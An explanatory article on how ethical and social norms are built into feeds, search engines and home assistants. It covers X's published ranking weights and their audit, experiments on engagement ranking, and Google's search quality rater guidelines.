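# Ethical and social norms in recommendation, search and home-assistant systems

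## What a norm is, and how feeds, search engines and home assistants work

Recommender systems, search engines and home assistants are software that selects what people see and hear. A recommender system selects and orders items for a person, usually without a typed query. The most familiar example is a social network's feed, a column of posts that refills as the reader scrolls. A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of pages or, increasingly, an answer. A home assistant is a voice- or camera-based system that answers questions, operates other devices or monitors a household.

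Search is the oldest of these technologies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* traces it to the memex, which the American science administrator Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945 as a machine for following trails through stored documents. The first engine on the internet, ARCHIE, searched little more than file names. Recommender systems grew out of the "collaborative filtering" programs of the 1990s, which matched people with similar tastes, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, which appeared in 2011, came last.

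All of this software operates in situations where people already have standards, such as what counts as a trustworthy answer or what a visitor may overhear. Before asking whether the software follows those standards, one has to know what it means to follow a standard.

### Norms, values, rules and regularities

A norm is a standard of what people ought or ought not to do in a kind of situation. For example, a guest staying with a family ought not to read the family's post, even if some of it is already open. That remains a norm even if a guest reads it anyway. Norms mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden (Setman and Kelly, 2020). They can do so without being written down, and few hosts have ever explained to a guest that the post is private.

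A social norm is a norm that holds in a group because its members expect one another to follow it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) defines it more precisely. People follow a social norm on condition that they believe most people who matter to them in this matter follow it, and that most of those people think one ought to. Suppose the guest leaves the letters alone for these reasons. If he moved to a house where everybody opens everybody's letters and nobody minds, he might well start reading them. Another guest would still leave them alone, because she thinks reading them is wrong whatever the household does. In Bicchieri's terms, she is following a moral norm. Neither guest reads the letters in the first house, so an observer there could not tell which kind of norm each one follows.

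Values are broader than norms. Stray and colleagues borrow a definition of values from research on technology design, as what people "consider important in life". Privacy is the value behind the norm about the post, and also behind knocking on bedroom doors and not listening on the stairs. Values can conflict. Stray and colleagues mention a platform that could infer from someone's behaviour that they have a disease. Privacy counts against making the inference, but an early warning might help. The guest who notices a final demand from the electricity company faces a similar conflict. Caring about privacy does not by itself settle what he should do, though a norm comes closer to settling it.

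A rule is an instruction in a fixed form of words or code. After a bad experience, the family might pin up a note reading "Please do not touch the letters." This is a clumsy attempt to state the norm against reading other people's letters. A guest who lifts the post off a wet table breaks the rule but respects the norm, while one who reads an open letter without touching it follows the rule but violates the norm. Programmers often have the same problem when they try to express a norm in code.

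A regularity, finally, is only something that happens repeatedly. If all the family's letters are in Finnish and the guest reads no Finnish, the guest will leave the post unread all week, but not because of a norm. Bicchieri gives the example of umbrellas, which nearly everyone uses in the rain and would use whatever others did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from regularities by noting that people who see themselves as bound by a rule take it as a reason to act, which a description of their habits from outside leaves out.

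Prohibitions are especially hard to detect from outside because, as Bicchieri observes, people typically don't do what a norm forbids, so there is nothing to see. Detecting a prohibition requires changing the circumstances, for example by leaving out a letter written in the guest's own language. Bicchieri's experiments change what people believe about how others behave and test whether their own behavior changes too. An observer can also wrongly conclude that a norm is absent because people rarely do what it requires. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms recounts a 1972 study of the Ik, a people who were starving at the time, in which hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer who looked only for sharing would have found little, yet the hunters' evasions make sense only if a norm of sharing was still in force.

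The same caution applies to machines. A home assistant that has never read a private letter aloud may simply have no camera.

### How the systems work

A feed has to select from far more posts than anyone could read. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed and a description of its steps. The software first gathers recent posts from accounts the reader follows, along with posts by strangers. To find the strangers' posts, it turns the reader's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts that best match the reader. It then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen and posts by authors the reader has blocked. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely the reader is to react in each of fifteen ways, which include liking, replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. A formula combines these predictions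 into a score, using a weight for each reaction, and a last filter removes spam, violence and gore from the highest-scoring posts. At nearly every step, people at the company have to decide what is good or proper, including whether to show strangers' posts, which reactions count in a post's favour, how often one author may appear and what counts as gore. Such decisions are still needed after bad material is removed. Stray and colleagues point out that a news recommender that avoids false stories still needs some basis for choosing among the rest.

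A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Google divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Programs called crawlers discover and download pages; other software analyses them, chooses one page to represent each group of near-identical copies, and stores the results in an index. When a query arrives, the engine matches it against the index and ranks the matches, using factors such as the user's location and device. Many engines now also compose a direct answer and place it above the links. Google states that nobody can pay for a better position in its ranking, which is a norm about proper conduct. Ranking also involves less visible choices about what counts as useful. Google's stated aim is to find the "most relevant, useful results" among hundreds of billions of pages, but what is useful depends on who is searching and why. Somebody who types the name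 of a medicine might want the manufacturer's page, a health service's leaflet or a forum where patients complain about side effects. All of these match the query, so putting one first requires a judgement about what a good answer to a medical question is. Composing a single answer requires a stronger judgement, because the reader may never look at the alternatives.

A home assistant senses, interprets, and then responds or acts. In a typical voice assistant, the microphone stays on so that software can detect a wake word. The device then usually sends the recording to the company's servers, where software turns the speech into text, works out what the speaker wants and selects a reply or a command. People mostly use voice assistants to play music, look things up and control other devices, according to *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues,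 2023), which covers 117 papers. A camera system responds to movement or a face instead of a wake word, and may send an alert instead of a reply. Designers must decide when recording starts, whether a child's order counts as much as a parent's, what tone the voice takes, how long the company keeps the data, and who learns what the sensors pick up, which can include people well outside the household. Seymour and colleagues note that legal scholars began to look more closely at how such data is protected after police sought to use recordings from Amazon's Alexa in a murder trial.

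### Four senses of "encode"

People often say that a system "encodes" a norm, but they can mean different things. Suppose a home assistant with a hall camera never reads the family's letters aloud to visitors.

A home assistant might decline a visitor's request to read someone else's letter for several reasons. A programmer may have written a rule that it returns no text if the image contains a letter. A designer may have shipped it with text recognition switched off, a default that favours privacy even though no line of the code mentions letters. If the assistant runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, the model may have learned from that text to treat letters as private, even if nobody at the company ever thought about post. Or the family may have stated a norm, "nobody reads another person's post", and the software looks it up, compares the visitor's request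 with it and declines.

The difference shows when the grandmother, whose sight is failing, asks the assistant to read her a letter addressed to her. The written rule forbids it. The default also prevents it until somebody changes the setting, after which the assistant may read anyone's letters to anyone. The learned pattern's result is hard to predict and may depend on how she words the request. Only the stated norm gives the right result for the right reason, and only if the software can tell whose letter it is and who is speaking, which is difficult with a camera in a hall.

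*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a hypothetical house that consults norms in this way. Its sensors detect that a teenager is smoking marijuana. The system stores norms from the family, the manufacturer and the law, along with the values each norm serves. It has to choose whether to do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police. The norms conflict, so the system has to resolve the conflict as well as look them up.

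Most working systems combine written rules, designers' choices and learned patterns. In X's feed, a written rule removes blocked authors. Designers chose the ranking weights and added a step that lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise fill the page. The fifteen predictions are learned patterns. If readers in the training data mostly replied to insults, the model will predict replies to insults, even if no one wanted that. X says that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may be a fair description of how the model judges relevance, but people still chose the filters and weights around it.

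The feed's main scoring step adds up predicted reactions without consulting any stated norms. The code also includes classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories, to enforce the platform's policies. A classifier trained on posts already marked as violations can be said to "encode" a policy, and so can a language model that receives the policy's text along with each post, but the first is a learned stand-in for the policy, while the second comes much closer to consulting it.

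Writing a rule into a system does not guarantee the conduct either. On 16 August 2026, the first day of Brazil's official election campaign, X switched on a filter that keeps posts by candidates out of the For You feeds of people who do not follow them. A judge of the electoral court told The Brazilian Report (2026) that the vote should be free and voluntary, so an algorithm should not push candidates at people who never chose to follow them. Here the value is a free vote, the norm is that platforms ought not to push candidates in this way, and the rule is the filter. The regularity in X's feeds, however, did not match the norm. A Tarde's *X descumpre filtro do TSE e recomenda perfis de candidatos* relays a count by the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, which found that the filter's list held 665 accounts on 25 August, while candidates had declared more than 2,100. Folha's reporters opened two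 accounts, followed no candidates and still found candidates' posts in the feed. X extended the list to almost 2,400 accounts that night, and the reporters then found no more such posts from declared accounts. TNOnline's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE e pede suspensão de filtro* reports that the company later admitted to the court that it had not updated the list between 14 and 25 August. X also argued, reasonably at least for those days, that a filter built on incomplete lists can create the inequality between candidates that the court wanted to prevent.

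### Moor's implicit and explicit agents

The philosopher James Moor proposed a widely used classification of machines in 2006 and restated it in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in 2009. He uses "agent" loosely, for software as well as robots. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation helps or harms people, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. At the other extreme are full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, who have consciousness and free will. The useful distinction is among the agents between these extremes.

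An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are cash machines, which must hand out the right amount and often limit daily withdrawals, and aircraft alarms that warn pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can take in ethical information about many kinds of situation, work out what ought to happen in each, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Such an agent acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Liao and colleagues point out that the builder of an implicit agent can reconcile the family's wishes, the manufacturer's wishes and the law beforehand, whereas an explicit agent has to reconcile them itself, in the situation.

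A system that follows written rules or its designers' defaults is an implicit ethical agent, while one that reasons from stated norms may be an explicit one. A system that follows learned patterns is harder to classify. Moor allowed that a neural network might acquire ethical insight through training, but it might equally learn only an automatic response.

Moor's "implicit" also describes the machine, not the norm. An implicit norm is a standard that a design choice or learned pattern puts into effect without anyone having stated it. An explicit norm is one that somebody has stated, and that the system consults or people can use to check the system. The Brazilian filter is an implicit agent in Moor's sense because it matches accounts against a list without weighing any considerations. But the norm it serves is explicit, so reporters could show that the feed was breaking it.

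In 2009 Moor thought sophisticated explicit agents were still science fiction. Language models can now read a household's stated norms and apply them to a case nobody foresaw, which matches at least the outward behaviour he described. He suggested judging a machine's competence at this either by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify them. He preferred justifications because people disagree so much about the decisions. That preference looks doubtful for language models. If a model can write a persuasive defence both of reading the letter and of leaving it on the table, its justification doesn't show which norm, if any, produced its decision. Giving it many similar cases and checking whether it treats them alike would provide better evidence.

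## How a feed's scoring formula decides what is promoted

A feed's standards are easier to inspect than a language model's justifications, because many of them take the form of numbers. The formula that turns X's predictions about a reader into a score for each post is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

S is the post's score, p₁ is the predicted probability of the first reaction, and w₁ is that reaction's weight. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top of the feed. Position matters a good deal because the average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about how much each reaction is worth.

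Suppose two posts compete for the top of one reader's feed. Post A is a photograph of a neighbour's dog, and the model gives the reader a 0.20 probability of liking it and a 0.005 probability of replying. Post B is a complaint about a new cycle lane, with 0.02 for a like and 0.015 for a reply. Under the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a like counts 0.5 and a reply 13.5:

A: (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.005 × 13.5) = 0.1675

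B: (0.02 × 0.5) + (0.015 × 13.5) = 0.2125

Under the earlier weights, the cycle lane post (post B) ranks higher, although the reader is ten times as likely to like the dog post (post A). In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0 and left the like weight at 0.5. Post A now scores 0.125 and post B 0.085, so the dog post ranks higher for the same reader. The posts tie when the reply weight is exactly 9, so whoever sets it at any other number decides which post is promoted.

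When a reader and an author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight of the author's original posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code. If the reader has this mutual follow with both authors, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.31, so the cycle lane post ranks first again.

### What the weights reward

According to figures cited by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), a reply counted as much as 27 likes under the 2023 weights, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted as much as 150. This suggests a view of good conversation as back-and-forth exchange. By that standard, a post that people read and silently approve of does poorly. The formula also does not factor in what a reply says, so an insult raises a post's score as much as a correction does.

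The August 2026 list is longer. These are the main weights, as given by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and, for viewing time, by *A Like Is Worth 0.5*:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Using the ordinary share function | 2 |
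| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Taken at face value, the list favours posts that people pass on. A reply still counts as much as ten likes, but copying the link counts as much as forty, and the conversation that follows may happen where X cannot see it. Clicks on the author's profile now count for less. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 12 points as the 2023 value of what the file called a "good" profile click, while *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) puts a profile click at zero in the August list. The two files may not define the click in the same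 way.

The weights can't quite be taken at face value, however, because they also allow for how often people do each thing, according to a comment in X's code. X's engineers explained that each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, and that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. They added this correction the day after the August list came out, because many readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. By the engineers' figures, the average report term subtracts less than half of what the average like term adds. Differences in frequency may also explain why a block carries a smaller penalty than a mute, which would be odd if the weights measured disapproval alone.

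The same caution applies to the fall in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If the newer model predicts more replies than the old one, replies may have kept much of their influence. Working out what a company values would require the typical probabilities as well as the weights. The reversal between the dog and the cycle lane still holds, because the probabilities in that example stay fixed.

X has continued to adjust the weights. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the weight for a like has risen to 0.708 and that the weight for "not interested" has fallen in steps to −55.72. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the language model Claude, also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post with the reply label gets no credit for the replies that the model predicts. Mick could not confirm that this penalty is in force, because one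 switch is missing from the public code. If it applied to the complaint about the cycle lane, the post's score under the August weights would drop from 0.085 to 0.01. Under this norm, replies count in a post's favour unless the author fished for them, a distinction that no weight can express. To apply it, a language model has to judge the post before the formula scores it.

### What follows from adding reactions together

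Adding weighted predictions into a single score carries the norm that any reaction can stand in for any other at a fixed rate, whatever the weights. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". Under the 2023 weights, a post that loses 0.01 in reply probability can make up the loss with an extra 0.27 in like probability. Changing the weights changes this rate, but the reactions remain interchangeable. A platform that wanted to promote only posts that people will answer could not do so by raising the reply weight, since enough predicted likes would always compensate.

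Li and Gao classify likes and reposts as fast reactions, and replies and quotes as slow ones that take some thought. They compared posts about the 2024 US election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility sources. They then rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation and tried different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source, and sometimes widened it. A gate that scales down a post's score when predicted slow reactions fall below a threshold worked better. In the simulation, it moved exposure away from low-credibility sources without reducing engagement. With a threshold of, say, 0.01 for replies, the dog photograph would lose part of its score however many people were likely to like it.

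The finding held across 46 robustness checks, but the users were simulated, and the labels describe the sites that posts link to, not the truth of any claim. Treating replies as thoughtful also seems generous. Many are a single rude word, and a gate that opens for predicted replies would let through quarrels as well as discussion. It would also hold back the dog post, which has nothing to do with the problem.

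X's software also adjusts scores after adding them up. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's second post in a batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts by strangers keep 75%, as do replies and reposts by accounts the reader follows. One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. These adjustments resemble the manners of a well-run meeting, where nobody speaks all the time, invited guests come before strangers, and newcomers get a turn. They can change the order of posts with similar scores. Under the August weights, the dog photograph scores 0.125 and the cycle lane post 0.085, but if the photograph is its author's second post in the batch, its score drops to 0.078 and it ranks below the cycle lane post.

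### How Facebook and YouTube changed their objectives

Facebook and YouTube had trouble choosing what to reward before X published anything. In 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty. The company said it wanted to bring friends and family closer. But people also comment when they are furious, and Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a Washington Post analysis of how the company kept revising its weights for emojis, videos and subjects. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry emoji, once five times that of a like, to zero.

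In 2012 YouTube replaced clicks with viewing time as its main objective, because a misleading title can win a click but seldom holds anyone for long. But people also sit through videos they later regret, so the company began asking some viewers to rate what they had watched from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, explained in 2021 that only videos with four or five stars counted towards what the company called "valued watchtime". A survey reflects people's considered judgement better than a click does, but it still measures satisfaction, and a video that flatters viewers with falsehoods can satisfy them as much as a good documentary.

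### What X has released, and what an audit could see

X's "open-source algorithm" has had several releases, the first published by Twitter on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the code did not include the ranking weights. The company published them separately because it changed them so often. The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against reading this as a two- to fourfold gain in readers, because a score's effect on reach depends on how users then respond.

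In September 2025 X updated the same repository, adding about 65,000 lines and introducing Grok, its own language model. In January 2026 X opened a separate repository with a rewritten system, which uses a model based on Grok to make the predictions but keeps the weighted sum. Researchers told Engadget that the new code gave them little of the transparency they needed (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). X added the weights in the table above to this newer repository on 13 August.

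Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 version in a paper of November 2026. The code runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read from the beginning, so they used what they call a backwards walk, starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to the code, model or data that produced it. They set aside any code that the running feed no longer reaches. Abandoned parts of the 2023 system still refer to 36 settings that no longer exist, and each of these would otherwise have looked like something X was hiding. Each trail ended either inside the release or at a "dead-end", where live code depends on something X has not published.

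The audit sorts components into four tiers:

- **Fully inspectable:** the release contains both the logic and the numbers, as with the rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is visible, but X sets the numbers elsewhere. The discount on strangers' posts is 0.75 in the code, for example, and may be something else in use.
- **Interface only:** the code sends a request and receives an answer, and what happens in between is missing. The ranking models belong here.
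- **Opaque:** the code mentions a component by name and nothing more, as with a table of "evergreen" content.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in the public code, including both ranking models, the origin of the evergreen table and the working values of thirty ranking weights. The public code sets all thirty weights to zero, which would give every post a weighted sum of zero. An outsider could see which reactions the system predicts but not which ones raise a post's score. The explicit boosts for paying subscribers no longer run, but the ranking model still receives each author's subscription status and may or may not have learned to favour subscribers.

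When switched on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, covering gore, adult content, spam, violence, low quality and "slop", among other things. Four filters can remove posts based on these labels, and the ranking model also receives some of them. The release doesn't define slop or low quality. It includes code that receives Grok's labels, but the instructions given to Grok, the model itself and the full set of labels remain private. Someone whose post is removed could learn that it was labelled as spam, but not what would have made it acceptable. Publishing the instructions would only partly help, because Grok might label the same post differently on a second run.

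One label describes a post's political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and the auditors found nothing in the release to contradict this. They did find code, off by default, that can record how many posts of each kind a particular viewer received. They could not tell from the code alone whether X had turned it on, or which other optional parts of the system were running.

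The August 2026 release fills one of these gaps for the newer system by publishing the weights. According to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X still withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would use them to evade detection. That is a fair reason for keeping a spam detector private, but a weaker one for withholding a standard of quality, which writers could follow only if they knew it. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) argue in *Mapping Value(s) in AI* that even access to source code and trained models would leave much to explain about why designers decided as they did. For example, the August file lists the reply weight as 5.0 without explaining why X chose that value.

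### Experiments on engagement ranking

Researchers cannot learn from a feed's code how it affects readers, so they have compared feeds ranked by engagement with chronological feeds. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 users, about ten posts that the algorithm had put at the top and about ten that a chronological feed would have shown, then asked the users about them. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those from the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones.

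Because each person saw both selections, differences between people cannot explain the result. The weights alone may not explain it either, because the ranked timeline included posts by strangers, while the chronological one showed only posts from accounts the user followed. Some of the extra anger may therefore have come from including strangers' posts rather than from how the formula ranked them. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger but risked showing people more posts from their own side.

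Changing what people read does not necessarily change what they think. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other side did not measurably change.

A field experiment on X had different results. For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on several questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Moving the other way had no comparable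 effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If so, the Meta experiment may have missed a similar effect, because it only took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years.

The result also fits an older finding by Twitter's own researchers, which Bekavac and Mayer recount, that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. None of the published weights is based on political leaning, but a formula that rewards reactions can still favour one side if that side's posts draw more of them, and a model trained on past reactions can learn to predict this. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that biases once visible in X's code are now inside the trained model. The experiments cannot confirm that, because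 they measured the feed as a whole, and in 2023 the feed still used the older system.

### Objectives besides engagement

Engagement is only one of the purposes a ranking can serve. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, distinguish sixteen categories of objective. The first, independent advice, is their benchmark, and the other fifteen, including "engagement and retention", are reasons a platform might depart from it.

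Six categories concern immediate gain, including selling the platform's own offers, sponsored recommendations, creating space for advertisements and learning users' preferences. Engagement belongs to a group concerning future gain, which also includes shaping how people perceive their options, steering demand for operational reasons and making users depend on the company's other products. The last group covers persuasion on behalf of third parties, ideological and social influence, the public interest, and the platform's own integrity and safety.

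Several of these are visible in X's feed. Its spam filters serve integrity and safety. The filter on Brazilian candidates serves a public interest that a court defined. Advertising also affects the order of posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a step that rearranges posts after the ranking so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. A post can therefore move down the page for a reason unrelated to its score or its reader.

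Franck and Peitz warn that a platform's design does not by itself reveal its objective. X may boost little-known authors to give newcomers a fair hearing, but the boost also gives X data on how readers react to authors it knows little about, which would count as learning preferences. The weight of 20 for copying a link is just as ambiguous. People copy links to posts they think are worth showing to a friend, and some of those friends will open X to read them.

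## How search engines apply written standards of quality and decency

Unlike X, which has published how much a reply counts in its ranking without explaining why, Google keeps its ranking formula secret. It does explain at length what it considers a good search result, in a manual for the contractors who grade its results. The manual, *General Guidelines* (2025), runs to 182 pages. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the September 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, and cites Google's 2023 figure of about 16,000 graders, or "raters". Google published the full manual only in 2015, after copies had leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012.

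### What raters judge

Raters typically give a result two ratings. Page quality runs from Lowest to Highest, and raters must ignore the query when they assign it. Needs met runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets and measures how well the result serves people who typed that query. The two ratings can differ widely. In one of Google's examples, somebody asks how many octaves a guitar has, and the result gives the number for a piano, with a link to a good page about pianos. The page deserves a medium to high quality rating, but the result is rated Fails to Meet because it doesn't answer the question.

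To rate a page's quality, the rater first identifies its purpose. A page that exists to harm or deceive people, or that contains harmful content, gets the lowest rating however well made it is. Otherwise the rating depends on how well the page achieves its purpose, so a joke page can score as high as an encyclopedia article. The rater considers the effort, originality and skill behind the content, checks facts where they matter, and looks up the reputation of the site and the author in independent sources.

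Google's criteria for whether to believe a page are experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, or E-E-A-T. Experience means that the author has used or lived through what the page describes. Expertise is knowledge or skill in the subject, which an electrician has for rewiring a house but a lover of old houses may not. Authoritativeness means being the recognised source, as a government's passport page is for renewing a passport. Trust is the extent to which a page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable. Google treats the other three criteria as support for trust, but a financial scam is untrustworthy even if its author has a lot of experience running scams.

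Google applies a higher standard to topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life". These cover health and safety, financial security, government and society, and anything else that could seriously hurt people. Some topics, such as self-harm, qualify because they are dangerous in themselves, and others because a mistake could do damage. Evacuation routes for a tsunami qualify, unlike the winners of a music award. A weather forecast falls in between, since a slightly wrong one seldom hurts anyone. A rater who is unsure can ask whether a careful person would consult an expert, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend.

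Advice on these topics must agree with well-established expert consensus, but non-experts may also write about them. A comparison of treatments for liver cancer should come from specialists. A forum where patients describe coping with treatment can also rate highly for the experience it shares, provided that nothing in it is unsafe or contradicts the consensus. A new citizen's account of voting for the first time can earn the highest rating, but it gets the lowest if it gives the wrong polling date, even by mistake.

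The consensus rule protects people who cannot judge medical claims for themselves. But a doctor who is right before her colleagues agree with her could receive the lowest rating when her advice would be dangerous if wrong. Google exempts reasonably debatable questions, such as which health-care system works best. Its particular concern about unfounded theories that "could erode confidence in public institutions" is more contestable. Raters may mark down such a theory only if it has no reasonable basis, but the norm would also benefit institutions that deserve little confidence.

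### From a rating to a ranking change

Suppose Google's engineers want to favour newer pages. For the query "symptoms of dehydration", the change would lift a recent page by an unqualified writer above a hospital's page. A rater in Texas receives the query with its language and country. Google tells her to represent the people who live there and to leave out her own opinions, religion and politics. She sees the current results beside those from the proposed version, a common format that *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes. She gives the newer page a low quality rating because its author shows no medical knowledge. She also marks it as failing to meet the searcher's need, because unreliable medical advice is unhelpful even when it is on topic. The hospital's page does well on both ratings.

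Google then combines her ratings with those of other raters. According to Rijo, Pandu Nayak, then the company's vice-president of search, explained the process in court in 2023. Google uses the ratings of individual results to score each query, then combines the scores for a sample of queries into one figure from 0 to 100, called "information satisfaction". Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower this figure by about half a point.

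The change did badly on dehydration, but it may do well on football scores and cinema times, for which people want the newest page. If those gains are large enough, the overall figure rises, just as a gain in one part of X's weighted sum can offset a loss in another. Better results for cinema times could therefore outweigh worse medical advice, unless Google also examines medical queries separately.

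Google may then test a promising change in a live experiment. It gives the change to a small, randomly chosen share of users and records whether they click on the new feature or scroll past it, and whether the change slows the page down. In 2023 the company ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons and 16,871 live experiments, and launched 4,781 changes.

The rater's score helps Google decide whether to adopt a formula that would rank the unqualified writer's page along with every other, but it does not directly move that page. Google relies on formulas because people could never rate every page on the web. It also uses ratings as examples of helpful and unhelpful results, and Rijo reports that, according to court records, its systems learn partly from these ratings. A system that learns from raters can apply something like their judgement to pages no rater has seen,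 so the engine partly applies a learned imitation of the manual that people use to check it.

Google has recently begun to direct the same norms at people who write web pages. In October 2026 it copied the raters' criteria of effort, originality, skill and accuracy into its advice for site owners, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*. It also warned them against inventing authors with AI-generated portraits and false credentials, which it said makes a page untrustworthy to its "automated quality systems". Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance* points out that Google did not explain how those systems would recognise an invented author. Following the manual does not guarantee a page a good position in search results. Google's John Mueller cautioned in May 2026 that the manual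 is "not a guide for search ranking", according to Search Engine Roundtable.

### Rules of decency and safety

Google sometimes puts decency ahead of what most searchers want. Its raters must give the lowest needs-met rating to a pornographic page that appears for "girls" or "mothers and daughters". For an ambiguous query such as "breast", they must assume that the person wants health or anatomy information, even if many searchers want pornography. When a query clearly asks for pornography, they judge whether the page fits the request, as they would for any other subject. The norm is that nobody should come across pornography uninvited. It makes sense to apply it even when most searchers want pornography, because they can easily add a word to the query, whereas a child looking for a diagram would already have seen the image.

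What counts as pornography depends on the country, and Google asks raters to apply their own country's standards. For sexual images of children, however, raters everywhere must follow United States federal law.

Other rules directly change what users see. Google's SafeSearch setting can filter out explicit results or blur explicit images. By default, Google filters results for users it believes are under 18 and blurs explicit images for most others. The norm is that adults may see explicit images only if they choose to, and that children need stronger protection.

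Autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a query, follows a stricter standard than search results do. Google removes suggestions that are hateful, sexually explicit, harassing or dangerous, but people can still search for the same words. On this view, people may ask offensive questions, but the search engine should not prompt them to.

In the United States, a search about ways to commit suicide brings up a crisis line's number above the results, although it might not belong there on relevance alone. The norm is to offer help to someone who may be in danger, even if they asked for something else. A novelist researching a plot has to scroll past the number, but that seems a minor inconvenience.

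Legal removals serve different norms. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, complained that searches for his name still returned newspaper notices from 1998 about his debts. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in his case that people can ask a search engine to remove results about them that are inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant. The results disappear only from searches for the person's name, and the newspaper's page stays online. The ruling reflects the norm that an old debt should not follow someone for life unless the public has a good reason to know about it. Copyright removals rest on the norm that an owner decides who may copy a work.

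### The charge of bias

These rules do not address an objection that Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum raised in 2000. They argued that search engines "systematically exclude certain sites and certain types of sites ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They feared that the web would come to serve those who were already prominent, instead of giving small groups the public voice it had seemed to offer. One reason was that engines ranked sites by links, much as scholarly papers are judged by their citations. A well-known site ranks higher, so more people find it and link to it, which raises it further. Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that competition would solve the problem, because users cannot notice that a page is missing if they never knew it existed. Google's founders had raised a related concern in 1998, warning that engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers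 and that even experts would find search engines hard to evaluate.

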